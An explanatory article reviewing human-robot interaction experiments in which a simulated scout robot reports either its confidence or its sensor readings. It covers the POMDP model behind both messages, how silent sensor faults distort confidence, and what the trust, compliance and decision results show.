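# Robots that report their confidence and robots that report their sensor evidence: effects on fault-finding, trust and reliance

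## What does a robot tell people when it reports its confidence or its sensor readings?

A robot that scouts, searches or inspects for a person usually ends with a verdict, such as "this building is safe", which the person must decide whether to act on. Its designers can have it support the verdict with a confidence report or a sensor report. A confidence report gives the robot's own probability that its verdict is right, for example "I am 78% confident". A sensor report lists what each sensor detected, for example that the camera saw no gunmen and the microphone picked up friendly talk. Researchers in human-robot interaction compare such messages because some people follow a machine when it is wrong and others ignore it when it is right.

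Ning Wang and David Pynadath of the University of Southern California and Susan Hill of the US Army Research Laboratory made the most direct comparison. From 2015 on, they ran experiments on a single simulated task, whose details affect what the results can show.

### The scout robot

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) describes a mission in which a participant, working in a web browser, searches eight buildings in a foreign town with a simulated robot. The robot scans each building first. It has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (the chemical sensor), a camera that can detect armed gunmen, and a microphone that can pick up conversation in a foreign language. It combines the readings into a verdict of safe or dangerous, and the participant then chooses whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on takes about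 30 seconds, as does taking it off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team must then restart the search of the town.

The penalty is there because obedience is not evidence of trust if the robot's mistakes have no consequences. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, point to earlier research in which people obeyed an incompetent robot when little was at stake. The designers also left out features that a video game would normally have, such as a map that turns red or green after a scan and a display of the raw sensor readings, so that participants learn about a danger in advance only from the robot. For some participants, the robot's camera is broken and misses gunmen, so the robot occasionally calls a dangerous building safe even though its other two sensors work.

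The robot can deliver one and the same assessment in three forms.

| Message | What the robot sends about a café that it judges safe |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "I think the place is safe." |
| Confidence report | The same verdict, then "I am 78% confident about this assessment." |
| Sensor report | The same verdict, then a sentence for each sensor: the chemical sensor has found no weapons, the camera image shows no gunmen, and "My microphone picked up a friendly conversation." |

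(In the researchers' own example the 78% goes with a verdict of danger. The sentence has the same form either way.)

When the robot reports only its verdict, participants can't tell a near-certainty from a close call. They can judge the verdict only by the robot's record so far, and in this task a bad record means a mission has already been lost.

The confidence report distinguishes strong verdicts from weak ones and lets people weigh what they would lose by each choice. Suppose that a death loses the team ten minutes to repeated searching, and that wearing protective gear takes an extra minute but protects completely. Going without the gear loses, on average, ten minutes multiplied by the probability of danger, so wearing it saves time on average whenever that probability is above 10%. If a robot is 78% confident that the café is safe, the chance of danger is 22% and going without gear loses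 an average of 2.2 minutes. Wearing the gear is therefore better, even though the verdict was "safe". This calculation holds only if verdicts given at 78% confidence are right about 78% of the time.

The participant cannot tell from the confidence figure where it came from. A confidence of 78% could result from a camera and a microphone that contradict each other, or from three sensors that weakly agree. The two cases call for different responses, since a contradiction may mean that a part is broken. Wang and colleagues also argue that people trying to repair a robot will not find out that the camera is at fault if they see only the percentage.

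A sensor report shows participants when the robot's sensors disagree. If the camera shows no gunmen but the microphone picks up hostile talk, a participant can decide to put the gear on whatever the robot's overall verdict. The report doesn't include how much weight each reading carried in that verdict, or how often the camera misses a gunman. The robot has an estimate of its camera's error rate, and the researchers wrote a sentence for reporting it ("My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time"), but they left that sentence out of the sensor report. Participants have to work out the weights from experience.

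It also matters which sensors the report covers. An earlier version left out the microphone. According to *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), participants could learn from that version that the camera was faulty, but they had no other evidence about gunmen, so they had to either guess when to wear the protective gear or wear it everywhere.

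General research on risk communication did not clearly show the designers whether to use numbers or descriptions. One survey they cite found that people like to receive probabilities as numbers, for accuracy, but pass them on in words. In another study, people gave numbers less weight when they also had anecdotal evidence. In a study of medical choices, patients said they preferred words but did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3".

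### Trust, compliance and appropriate reliance

In this field, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work draws on heavily, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it, because they have no time to switch it on or have more confidence in their own skill.

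The scout experiments keep attitude and behaviour apart in the same way. Trust there is a rating on a questionnaire of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, a scheme that the researchers took from the study of organisations. A participant who strongly agrees that the robot is capable of its job scores high on ability, the component on which the analyses concentrate. Compliance is the share of a participant's decisions that match the robot's recommendation, so that someone who does as the robot recommends at six buildings out of eight has a compliance of 75%. (Some researchers reserve "compliance" for responding to a warning and use "reliance" for carrying on when no warning comes. The scout measure counts both together.)

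Trust and compliance can each be high without the other. A participant who has little trust in the robot may still put the gear on at every warning because it takes only a minute. Another may trust the robot but wear the gear everywhere, even without a warning, because a mistake could be fatal. In the 2016 data, trust and compliance were only moderately correlated (0.43).

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underutilisation. For a robot that gives advice, misuse means following it when it is wrong, and disuse means ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See give real cases of both from older kinds of automation. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for a whole day and ran aground after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic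 controllers and lost much of the benefit. Similarly, a participant misuses the scout robot by walking unprotected into a building it has wrongly cleared, and disuses it by putting on gear for a building it has rightly cleared.

Appropriate reliance means following the robot when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Compliance is a poor measure of this. The robot with the broken camera is wrong about one time in six, or in four of the 24 verdicts it gives over three missions of eight buildings, leaving restarts aside. Suppose one participant follows the 20 correct verdicts and overrides the four wrong ones, while another follows all four wrong verdicts, dying each time, and overrides four of the correct ones. Both follow 20 of the 24 verdicts, so both have a compliance of 83%.

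A message that makes people think better of an unreliable robot pushes them towards misuse, so greater trust is not in itself a sensible aim. Lee and See ask for calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), a psychological study from Paderborn University, similarly says that researchers typically understand appropriate trust as trusting an AI system except where one notices or suspects an error. In the scout task, participants learn that a verdict was wrong by walking into the building, so a useful message has to give them grounds for suspicion beforehand.

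Lee and See note that people can trust a whole system or one of its parts, and that their trust can follow the system's long-run record or its state at a given moment. A confidence figure changes from building to building, so it helps people adjust their trust from moment to moment, but it describes the robot as a whole. A sensor report lets them keep trusting the chemical sensor while they discount the camera. People can trust selectively in this way. In industrial simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

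### From expert systems to robots

Programs that explain their own advice are much older than these robots. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists), to advise doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter in a 1984 book on the project, that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain what it does. A doctor could type WHY several times in a row to follow the reasoning up to the program's top goal, or type HOW to go down its other branches. MYCIN also attached numerical certainty factors to its conclusions, so it could give doctors both its reasons and a measure of their strength.

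The goal was acceptance, which is different from calibrated trust, and psychologists saw the danger once they measured trust directly. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students who had read a reason why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when it was unreliable. The researchers wrote the reason by hand and gave it to participants before they started work. The reason, which Wang and colleagues compare to an excuse, was therefore the same for every decision the aid made, and participants couldn't use it to tell which decisions to doubt.

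Their own project aimed to replace the excuse with statements that change from one decision to the next. The robot chooses its actions using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical method for deciding what to do when the true state of the world is hidden and observations are imperfect. It fills in ready-made sentences with information from this model, so nobody has to foresee the particular error or write an account of it.

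In *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (2015), Wang, Pynadath and Hill report the first trial, a pilot with 121 people. Some of them got the early sensor report, which covered only the chemical sensor and the camera. The report raised felt understanding from 5.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand the robot's decisions, which the papers call transparency. The report did not significantly raise mission success or trust in the robot's ability. The researchers' explanation is that participants may have understood that the camera was unreliable but still not known whether to spend a minute on the gear.

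So the researchers added the microphone to the sensor report and introduced the confidence report as an alternative. In 2016, both messages improved results with the faulty robot. Two papers describe this work. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations* covers 202 participants and all four versions of the message, while *Trust Calibration* covers 140 and leaves out the two-sensor version. The averages for the groups they share are nearly identical, which suggests that the papers share one set of data, rather than reporting an experiment and its replication.

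A comparison of the two messages has to judge decisions, fault-finding and trust separately. Decisions are judged by whether people choose protective gear where there is danger and save time by going without it where there is none. Fault-finding is judged by whether they can identify the broken part. Their feeling that they understand the robot is weak evidence of this, since they can be wrong. Trust has to be compared with what the robot can actually do, because a high rating is appropriate for a robot that works well but may be misplaced for one with a broken camera.

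## How does a robot produce the confidence figure and the sensor report?

The scout robot produces both messages from one decision model. The sensor report repeats the model's input readings, and the confidence report gives a probability the robot calculates from them. What people can learn about a broken camera from either message therefore depends on what the model contains and whether it describes the camera correctly.

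### The parts of the model

A POMDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, observations, an observation function and a reward function (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*).

A state is one complete way the world could be. For the scout, it covers where the robot and its teammate are, whether each building holds gunmen or chemicals, the teammate's health, any order the teammate has given, and the time used so far. The robot always knows the two locations, as if from GPS, but cannot directly observe what is inside a building. Its actions are to move to another point in the town and, on arrival, to declare the building safe or dangerous.

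A transition probability is the chance that an action will turn one state into another. Kaelbling and colleagues consider an office robot that sometimes overshoots a turn or fails to move. The scout's designers left out such errors, so every move succeeds, but the effect of a declaration is still uncertain because the teammate may not follow the robot's recommendation. If a building contains chemicals, declaring it safe has a high probability of harming the teammate's health, while declaring it dangerous has a low one.

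Observations are the readings that the sensors can return. The observation function, the robot's model of its sensors, gives the probability of each reading in each state. For instance, the chemical sensor will probably detect chemicals that are present but may miss them, and there is a small chance that it will raise a false alarm.

The observation function can be wrong about how accurate the robot's sensors are. Wang and colleagues note that they can make the robot less capable either by controlling the readings it receives or by letting it overestimate or underestimate its sensors' accuracy. The difference matters for both the confidence figure and the sensor report. A robot with a poor camera and an accurate observation function accounts for the camera's weakness in everything it computes. If the function still describes a good camera, the robot has a silent fault, which is a sensor failure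 that its calculations do not account for.

The last part, the reward function, assigns a number to each state. The scout's reward is highest when its teammate has searched every building. It rises with the teammate's health and falls as time passes. The designers choose how to weight these goals, and the weights affect the robot's verdict.

### From readings to belief

Since the robot can't observe the state directly, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state it considers possible. After each action and reading it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

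b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, a is the action just taken and o is the reading. T is the transition probability and O is the observation function. The sum covers all the states the world might have been in before the action. Dividing by the overall probability of that reading makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A scan doesn't change what is inside a building, so the rule is simpler for the scout's verdicts. The robot multiplies its old probability for each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A reading that is more likely in a safe building than in a dangerous one raises the probability that the building is safe.

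Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed belief summarises the robot's whole history, so further detail about past readings would not improve the robot's estimate of the present state. The belief is convenient for choosing actions but unhelpful for repairs, because it contains nothing about the camera's condition unless the state includes it.

The accuracy of the belief depends on the model. Kaelbling and colleagues say that the belief represents the true probabilities because the agent computes it from a correct model of the world and of its observations. If the model is incorrect, the calculation still produces a figure, and the person who receives it cannot tell from the figure alone that the model is wrong.

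### From belief to verdict

To choose between "safe" and "dangerous", the robot calculates the expected reward of each declaration. For each possible state, it multiplies the reward the declaration would earn by its belief in that state, then adds up the results. It makes the declaration with the higher total. The robot does this calculation at each building, looking a limited number of steps ahead. This takes far less computation than working out in advance what to do for every belief it might hold.

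In a later version of the mission, used in *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), protective gear takes 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, and an injury delays the team by three minutes. The robot can weigh these delays when choosing its verdict, as a teammate does when choosing whether to wear the gear. Suppose that the robot values only time, the gear protects completely and the teammate follows the robot's recommendations. A warning then delays the team by 40 seconds, and a verdict of "safe" delays it, on average, by 180 seconds multiplied by the probability of danger. The robot should therefore give a warning whenever it estimates that probability to be above 40/180, or about 22%. A robot that also valued the teammate's health for its own sake would give a warning at a lower probability.

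A teammate who sometimes ignores the robot doesn't necessarily change this threshold. If they ignore both declarations equally often, say one time in ten, the difference between the two expected costs shrinks but changes sign at the same point.

The better verdict can therefore differ from the more probable state. With these time penalties, a robot that is 75% sure a building is safe should still call it dangerous, because going in without gear would lose 45 seconds on average. Its confidence is then awkward to report, because "I am 25% confident" would undercut a sensible warning and "I am 75% confident" would be true only of the opposite verdict. A confidence figure is easiest to interpret when the robot declares whichever state it thinks more probable.

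Sometimes the best action is to collect another reading. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). If it hears the tiger on the left again, it is about 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door gains nearly 7 points on average. The best long-run rule is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five.

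The scout's model allows for the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that a robot that gives little weight to time might scan a building repeatedly until it was almost certain. How much the repeated scans help depends on the sensor's real accuracy, and the robot's only information about that accuracy is its observation function.

### PsychSim and the six sentences

The calculations run on PsychSim, an open-source library from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT). The project dates from 2000, according to USC ICT's *PsychSim* page. The library was designed to simulate how people interact. It combines the kind of planning described above with recursive modelling, in which an agent forms beliefs about what others want and revises them based on their actions.

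Well before the scout, analysts who used PsychSim for social simulation needed to see why a simulated person had acted in a certain way so that they could find and correct errors in their models. The software showed them the whole calculation as a branching tree, which they could expand to follow each possible decision and its outcomes. According to Wang and colleagues, the tree was as transparent as possible, but the important points were often hard to find among the data. PsychSim therefore also measures how sensitive a decision is to each belief, observation and goal, and can highlight the ones that matter most.

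To make this possible, the software restricts how designers can write a model. In PsychSim's *Modeling* guide, a designer describes the world as a set of named features, assigns a probability to each possible value of a feature, and links the features with piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight-line segments. The guide states that this limits the relationships a designer can express. But people can read these functions more easily than ordinary program code, and the software can invert them, which the guide calls essential for automatic explanation.

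A tree of expected values is too much for a teammate standing outside a building to take in, so Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote a short sentence template for each part of the POMDP.

| What the robot reports | Part of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Actions | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | States | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Outcome risk | Transition probabilities | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (on entering without gear) |
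| Observation | Observations | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Sensor accuracy | Observation function | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward | Reward function | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

(NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical.)

The robot fills in the belief sentence by looking up its probability that the building is safe. It calculates the outcome risk by multiplying its belief in each possible state by the chance of injury there without gear, then adding the products. In the example, a 67% belief that the building is safe gives a 33% risk of injury, assuming that going unprotected into a dangerous building always leads to injury. The robot calculates sensor accuracy by using the observation function to find how often the camera would return something other than "gunmen"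 when gunmen are present. For the reward sentence, it computes the expected reward separately for each goal, here the teammate's survival and the speed of the mission, and picks a favourable or unfavourable sentence for each.

The researchers wrote an observation sentence for every reading a sensor can return, and the robot selects the one that matches, without doing any arithmetic.

A confidence report combines the decision and belief sentences, and a sensor report combines the decision sentence with an observation sentence for each sensor. Neither includes the accuracy sentence. In 2015, Wang and colleagues expected that sentence to be useful with a less capable robot, because a statement such as "My chemical sensor has a 20% chance of generating a false negative" might limit the damage that the robot's mistakes do to trust.

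The belief sentence changed between the pilot and the main experiment. In the pilot's list of templates, Wang and colleagues had the robot report a 67% probability that dangerous chemicals were present in the building, a statement that would make sense beside either verdict. By 2016 the robot instead reported its confidence in its own assessment, which doesn't indicate whether the remaining doubt concerns chemicals or gunmen.

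In both 2016 papers, Wang and colleagues note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, and that they use the probability to approximate the robot's confidence level. The approximation can leave things out, as a worked example shows.

### A camera and a microphone

This example uses invented numbers and ignores chemicals. Suppose that 30% of buildings contain a gunman. When a gunman is inside, the camera detects him 90% of the time and the microphone picks up suspicious talk 80% of the time. When there is no gunman, the camera raises a false alarm 5% of the time and the microphone 10%. Suppose also that the sensors err independently and that the robot declares whichever state is more probable.

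In the first building, both sensors are quiet. If a gunman were inside, the camera would miss him 10% of the time and the microphone 20%, so both would be quiet 2% of the time. If there were no gunman, both would be quiet 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). The robot weights each of these by its starting belief:

- gunman: 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006
- no gunman: 0.70 × 0.855 = 0.5985

The second figure makes up 99% of the total, so the robot declares the building safe with 99% confidence.

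In the second building the camera is quiet, but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. The products are now 0.024 for a gunman (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.80) and 0.0665 for no gunman (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.10). The robot still declares the building safe, with about 73% confidence, because a quiet reading from this camera is slightly stronger evidence than an alarm from this microphone, and most buildings are safe.

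If the robot had no microphone, a quiet camera alone would give products of 0.03 and 0.665, and a confidence of about 96%.

A probability is an incomplete measure of confidence. The robot's 73% is based on two readings that contradict each other, yet it is almost the same as the 70% chance of being safe that the robot gave the building before scanning anything.

### What happens when the camera fails

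Suppose the camera is dead and returns "no gunmen" whatever is in front of it. If the robot doesn't detect the fault, it keeps using the old detection and false-alarm rates, and its three confidence figures don't change. If it does detect the fault, it ignores the camera reading and updates its belief from the microphone alone, or not at all if it has no microphone.

| Readings | Confidence if the robot does not know | Confidence if the robot knows |
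|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone both quiet | 99% "safe" | 91% "safe" |
| Camera quiet, microphone suspicious | 73% "safe" | 77% "dangerous" |
| Camera quiet, no microphone | 96% "safe" | 70% "safe" |

The figures on the right are correct when the camera is dead. In the middle row, the fault reverses the robot's verdict. The microphone has probably picked up the sound of a real gunman, but the robot rejects that evidence because of a camera that isn't working.

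The observation function determines the size of the error. A quiet reading from a working camera is 9.5 times as likely when there is no gunman as when there is one (95% versus 10%), so the robot multiplies the odds of safety by 9.5. A dead camera gives a quiet reading whether or not there is a gunman, so its reading should not change the odds. The robot therefore overstates the odds of safety by a factor of 9.5 at every building, even where its confidence drops.

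So a silent fault lowers the confidence figure only when a working sensor disagrees with the broken one. The microphone alone causes the fall from 99% to 73%. The robot hasn't detected a problem with its camera, and it would report the same 73% if two working sensors conflicted. Wang and colleagues describe this mechanism in the scout, whose faulty camera occasionally produces readings that conflict with the others. The robot's confidence in its mistaken verdict is then lower.

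Of 1,000 buildings, 300 would hold a gunman, and a robot with a dead camera would declare all 300 safe. It would report 73% confidence at the 240 where its microphone picked up suspicious talk, and 99% at the 60 where it heard nothing. A teammate who was wary of the 73% verdicts would therefore avoid four-fifths of the mistakes. The 73% figure would still be badly wrong, because the microphone would also raise false alarms at 70 safe buildings. Only those 70 of the 310 buildings reported at 73%, or about 23%, would be safe. People would need a record of many verdicts and their outcomes to find this mismatch.

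For one sensor's reading to reveal a fault in another, both must also be able to detect the same danger. A working chemical sensor can't reveal that a camera is missing gunmen, because there may be no chemicals whether or not gunmen are present. The scout's early version, which had no microphone, had this weakness. The bottom row of the table shows the equivalent case, in which the robot reports 96% confidence at every building.

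The sensor report has the same limitation when the sensors agree. The robot reports that it has detected no armed gunmen whether its camera is dead or is working and sees nothing. When the microphone and camera disagree, the report shows the conflict but not which sensor is wrong. With these numbers, the camera would detect nothing while the microphone picked up suspicious sounds at about 9% of buildings if both sensors worked and at 31% if the camera were dead, so a teammate would need several visits to tell whether the camera was dead.

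Scanning again can worsen the error caused by a silent fault. The observation function treats each reading as new evidence, which is why the agent in the tiger problem gains by listening twice. A robot whose only sensor is a dead camera would go from 96% confidence after one quiet scan to 99.5% after two, without learning anything about the building.

A designer could reduce the problem by including the camera's condition in the state, so that the robot also holds a belief about it. Wang and colleagues don't list this among the scout's features. Suppose the robot in the example started with a 5% probability that its camera was dead. After a quiet camera and a suspicious microphone, that probability would rise to about 15%, and confidence in "safe" would be 66% instead of 73%. If both sensors were quiet, the probability of a dead camera would rise only to about 6%, and the robot would still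 report 99% confidence.

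## Which message worked better when the two were compared directly?

In the 2016 experiment, the confidence report worked slightly better than the sensor report, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real. People who received either message from the faulty robot made far better decisions than people who received only its verdict. Either message can alert a careful teammate when the robot's microphone contradicts its broken camera.

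### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 202 of them. Everyone had completed at least 500 jobs there and received $10 for a session planned to last 90 minutes. Few had any background in such missions; three had trained in reconnaissance or search and rescue, and one was on active military service.

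Each person worked with one robot for three missions of eight buildings and filled in a questionnaire after each mission. The researchers built eight versions of the robot by combining two levels of ability with four types of message. The perfect robot was always right. The faulty robot, which had a broken camera, sometimes called a building safe when gunmen were inside, but never called a safe building dangerous. Each version sent either a bare verdict, a two-sensor report (without the microphone), a three-sensor report or a confidence report.

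The researchers collected the data in two rounds. Participants in the first, the 2015 pilot, got the bare verdict or the two-sensor report. For the second, the researchers recruited new people to get the three-sensor report or the confidence report.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), a later reanalysis, reports that the researchers scripted the sensor readings in a fixed sequence. Everyone with the faulty robot therefore received the same right and wrong verdicts, and any difference in how well they did came from their own choices.

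A decision counted as correct if the person's choice of gear suited the building. The computer log recorded whether the mission succeeded. Time was limited, so a team could fail by restarting or putting on gear too often.

### Results with the faulty robot

| | Bare verdict | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 21 | 23 |
| Mission success | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
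| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

The three-sensor report and the confidence report each produced significantly more successful missions and correct decisions than the bare verdict and the two-sensor report. Compliance did not differ significantly. People's trust in the faulty robot rose with the quality of their decisions.

A person who always followed the faulty robot's recommendation would have decided correctly about 83% of the time. People who got the bare verdict or the two-sensor report did worse than that. They knew from experience that the robot was sometimes wrong, but they overrode it at the wrong buildings. People who got either of the other two messages did better than 83%, so they must have been able to tell some of the bad verdicts from the good ones.

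### Why two sensors were not enough

The two-sensor report was the same for a building that hid gunmen as for a safe building. In both cases, the robot reported that its chemical sensor had found no weapons and its camera had found no gunmen. Knowing that the camera was broken therefore didn't help people decide, as the pilot study had already suggested.

Wearing the gear everywhere would have taken about eight minutes of each mission. In the 2016 data, the two-sensor group completed even fewer missions than the group given only the verdict, though the difference was not significant.

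The microphone supplied the missing evidence. People had a reason to put the gear on at a building where the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, and to leave it off where it didn't.

Other things changed besides the microphone. The two-sensor message about a dangerous building ended by warning that entering without protective gear would be dangerous and that the gear would slow the person down a little. The researchers cut those sentences from the later messages because the text was long and a verdict of "dangerous" already implied them. They also describe the chemical sensor and the camera as the only sensors the simulated agent used in the earlier version. The three-sensor group came from the second round of recruitment. The microphone is still the most plausible cause of the doubled success rate, since dropping two redundant sentences seems unlikely to have had that effect,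 but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

### How much right and wrong advice people followed

Compliance rose slightly with the better messages. This can happen even if the messages help people override a faulty robot, because compliance includes following both right and wrong advice. The figures for correct decisions make it possible to separate the two.

Let *a* be the share of the robot's verdicts that are right, *r* the share of right verdicts that people follow, and *w* the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. Compliance, *c*, is everything they follow:

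c = a × r + (1 − a) × w

A participant has only two options at each building, so overriding a wrong verdict is always correct. Correct decisions, *k*, are therefore the right verdicts followed plus the wrong verdicts overridden:

k = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Adding the two equations eliminates *w*, and subtracting one from the other eliminates *r*:

r = (c + k − (1 − a)) ÷ 2a

w = (c − k + (1 − a)) ÷ 2(1 − a)

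In *Trust Calibration*, Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, so *a* is 5/6. For the confidence report, *r* is (0.846 + 0.919 − 0.167) ÷ 1.667, or about 96%. They did not publish these shares, so the figures below are estimates from their group averages.

| Message from the faulty robot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | about 78% | about 57% |
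| Two sensors | about 81% | about 59% |
| Three sensors | about 91% | about 33% |
| Confidence report | about 96% | about 28% |

People given just the robot's verdict followed it only somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they rejected more than a fifth of its good advice. Those given the three-sensor report or the confidence report were less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject good advice.

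People made the correct decision 20 percentage points more often with the confidence report than with the bare verdict. About 15 of those points came from following right verdicts and about 5 from overriding wrong ones, because the robot was right far more often than it was wrong. Overriding wrong verdicts mattered more to survival. Over the robot's four wrong verdicts, each person died an estimated 2.3 times or so with the bare verdict and about 1.1 times with the confidence report. The confidence group still completed 97% of its missions, so teams must often have had time to restart after one death and finish.

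The estimates depend on the robot's accuracy, and the sources disagree about it. Gurney and colleagues give 80% for the same robot. That figure can't be exact, because 19 correct verdicts out of 24 is 79% and 20 is 83%, but it is a fair test of the method. At 80% accuracy, the estimated share of wrong advice that people followed is about 56% with the bare verdict, 58% with two sensors, 36% with three and 32% with the confidence report. The ranking is unchanged, and the large gap between two sensors and three remains.

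Restarts are a harder problem because the formula assumes the same mix of right and wrong advice for everyone. A team that died had to search the town again, and if the logs counted those repeated decisions, the mix would differ between groups that died often and groups that didn't.

*Trust Calibration* found almost no correlation (0.05) between compliance and mission success across the people analysed, who worked with one robot or the other.

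### Results with the perfect robot

With the perfect robot, no message made a significant difference to mission success, correct decisions, trust or felt understanding. Wang and colleagues had hoped messages would reduce disuse, since people sometimes ignored even a perfect robot. They suggest that participants whose robot never erred had no reason to question its verdicts and may never have read the supporting sentences carefully.

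For the perfect robot, compliance and correct decisions are the same, so one row covers both. The researchers did not report its two-sensor figures separately, but these can be calculated from their averages for both robots together.

| | Bare verdict | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 77.4% | about 76% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Correct decisions | 93.4% | about 95% | 93.0% | 87.8% |

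The mission success row is a reason for caution. Both first-round groups completed about 77% of their missions, and both second-round groups completed more than 90%. Better decisions can't explain the difference, because the second-round groups made no more correct decisions than the first-round groups.

Dropouts may explain this. The researchers excluded participants who skipped survey questions or left the simulation, and Wang and colleagues noticed that this happened only where the robot offered explanations. The 2015 account of the first round analysed all 121 participants, so the missing people must have come almost entirely from the second round. That round was planned to have four groups of 25, but only about 81 people remained. People are probably more likely to leave during a failing mission than just after finishing one, and removing those people raises the success rate of the rest.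 The perfect robot's second-round groups are missing at least 13 of their 50 planned participants. If all of the missing people had failed every mission, including them would lower the success rate to below 70%.

The researchers may also have changed how they counted success. In 2015, Wang and colleagues reported that people with the perfect robot completed an average of 2.6 of their three missions (87%). The 2016 figures imply an average of 2.3 for what appear to be the same people. For the faulty robot, the average is 1.7 in the 2015 figures and 1.4 in the 2016 figures.

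Drop-outs alone can't account for the advantage of the two messages over the bare verdict. Fewer people are missing from the faulty robot's groups, six out of a planned 50. If all six had failed all three missions, success would have been 79% with the three-sensor report and 89% with the confidence report, against 52% with the bare verdict. But the jump in mission success from about half to nearly all probably overstates the effect of the messages, because success rose by about 17 points between rounds even with a robot that needed no explaining.

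Correct decisions are the better evidence. They rose by 15 to 20 points between rounds with the faulty robot but did not rise with the perfect one. The messages helped where there were mistakes to catch. The 2016 analysis of all four messages found no significant effect on correct decisions because it averaged over both robots, and the perfect robot's groups diluted the effect.

### Was there really no difference between the two messages?

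Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the confidence report and the three-sensor report on any measure they analysed. This does not show that the two messages work equally well, because a test for differences only measures how surprising the data would be if the messages had identical effects. To show that the effects are practically the same, researchers use an equivalence test, in which they choose in advance a difference too small to matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Neither of the 2016 papers reports an equivalence test.

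The groups were also small. *Trust Calibration* lists between 18 and 23 people in each group that received either message. It appears to have swapped the rows for the two robots, giving 19 people to the faulty robot with the confidence report and 18 to the faulty robot with the sensor report. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, give those groups as 23 and 21. The 97.1% success rate in *Trust Calibration* supports the 2017 figures, because it equals 67 out of 69 missions, or three missions each for 23 people. Nineteen people would have played 57 missions, and no whole number out of 57 gives 97.1%.

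The sensor group failed four missions out of 63 and the confidence group failed two out of 69. A difference of two missions is too small to justify choosing one type of message over the other, and results from just a few of the missing participants could reverse the order.

The confidence report led by 4.9 percentage points on correct decisions. The papers don't give the spread of individual scores, but their test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, if the spread was similar in every group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 3 points in favour of the sensor report to about 13 points in favour of the confidence report. Over 24 buildings, that range runs from just under one extra correct decision with the sensor report to about three extra with the confidence report. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also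 with a lead for the confidence report large enough to matter to a designer.

The two rounds matter less here than in the comparison with the bare verdict, because both of these groups were in the second round. People were randomly assigned to one message or the other, although dropout was not random.

People felt they understood the robot slightly better, however, when it listed its sensor readings, though this difference wasn't significant either. The table in *Trust Calibration* that averages over both robots shows the opposite, with 5.96 out of 7 for the confidence report and 5.52 for the sensor report, but these two averages were almost certainly swapped. The paper's more detailed table gives the confidence report 5.51 with the faulty robot and 5.53 with the perfect one, which can't average 5.96. It gives the sensor report 5.71 and 6.27, which can't average 5.52. The other 2016 paper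 has 5.51 for confidence and 5.93 for sensors.

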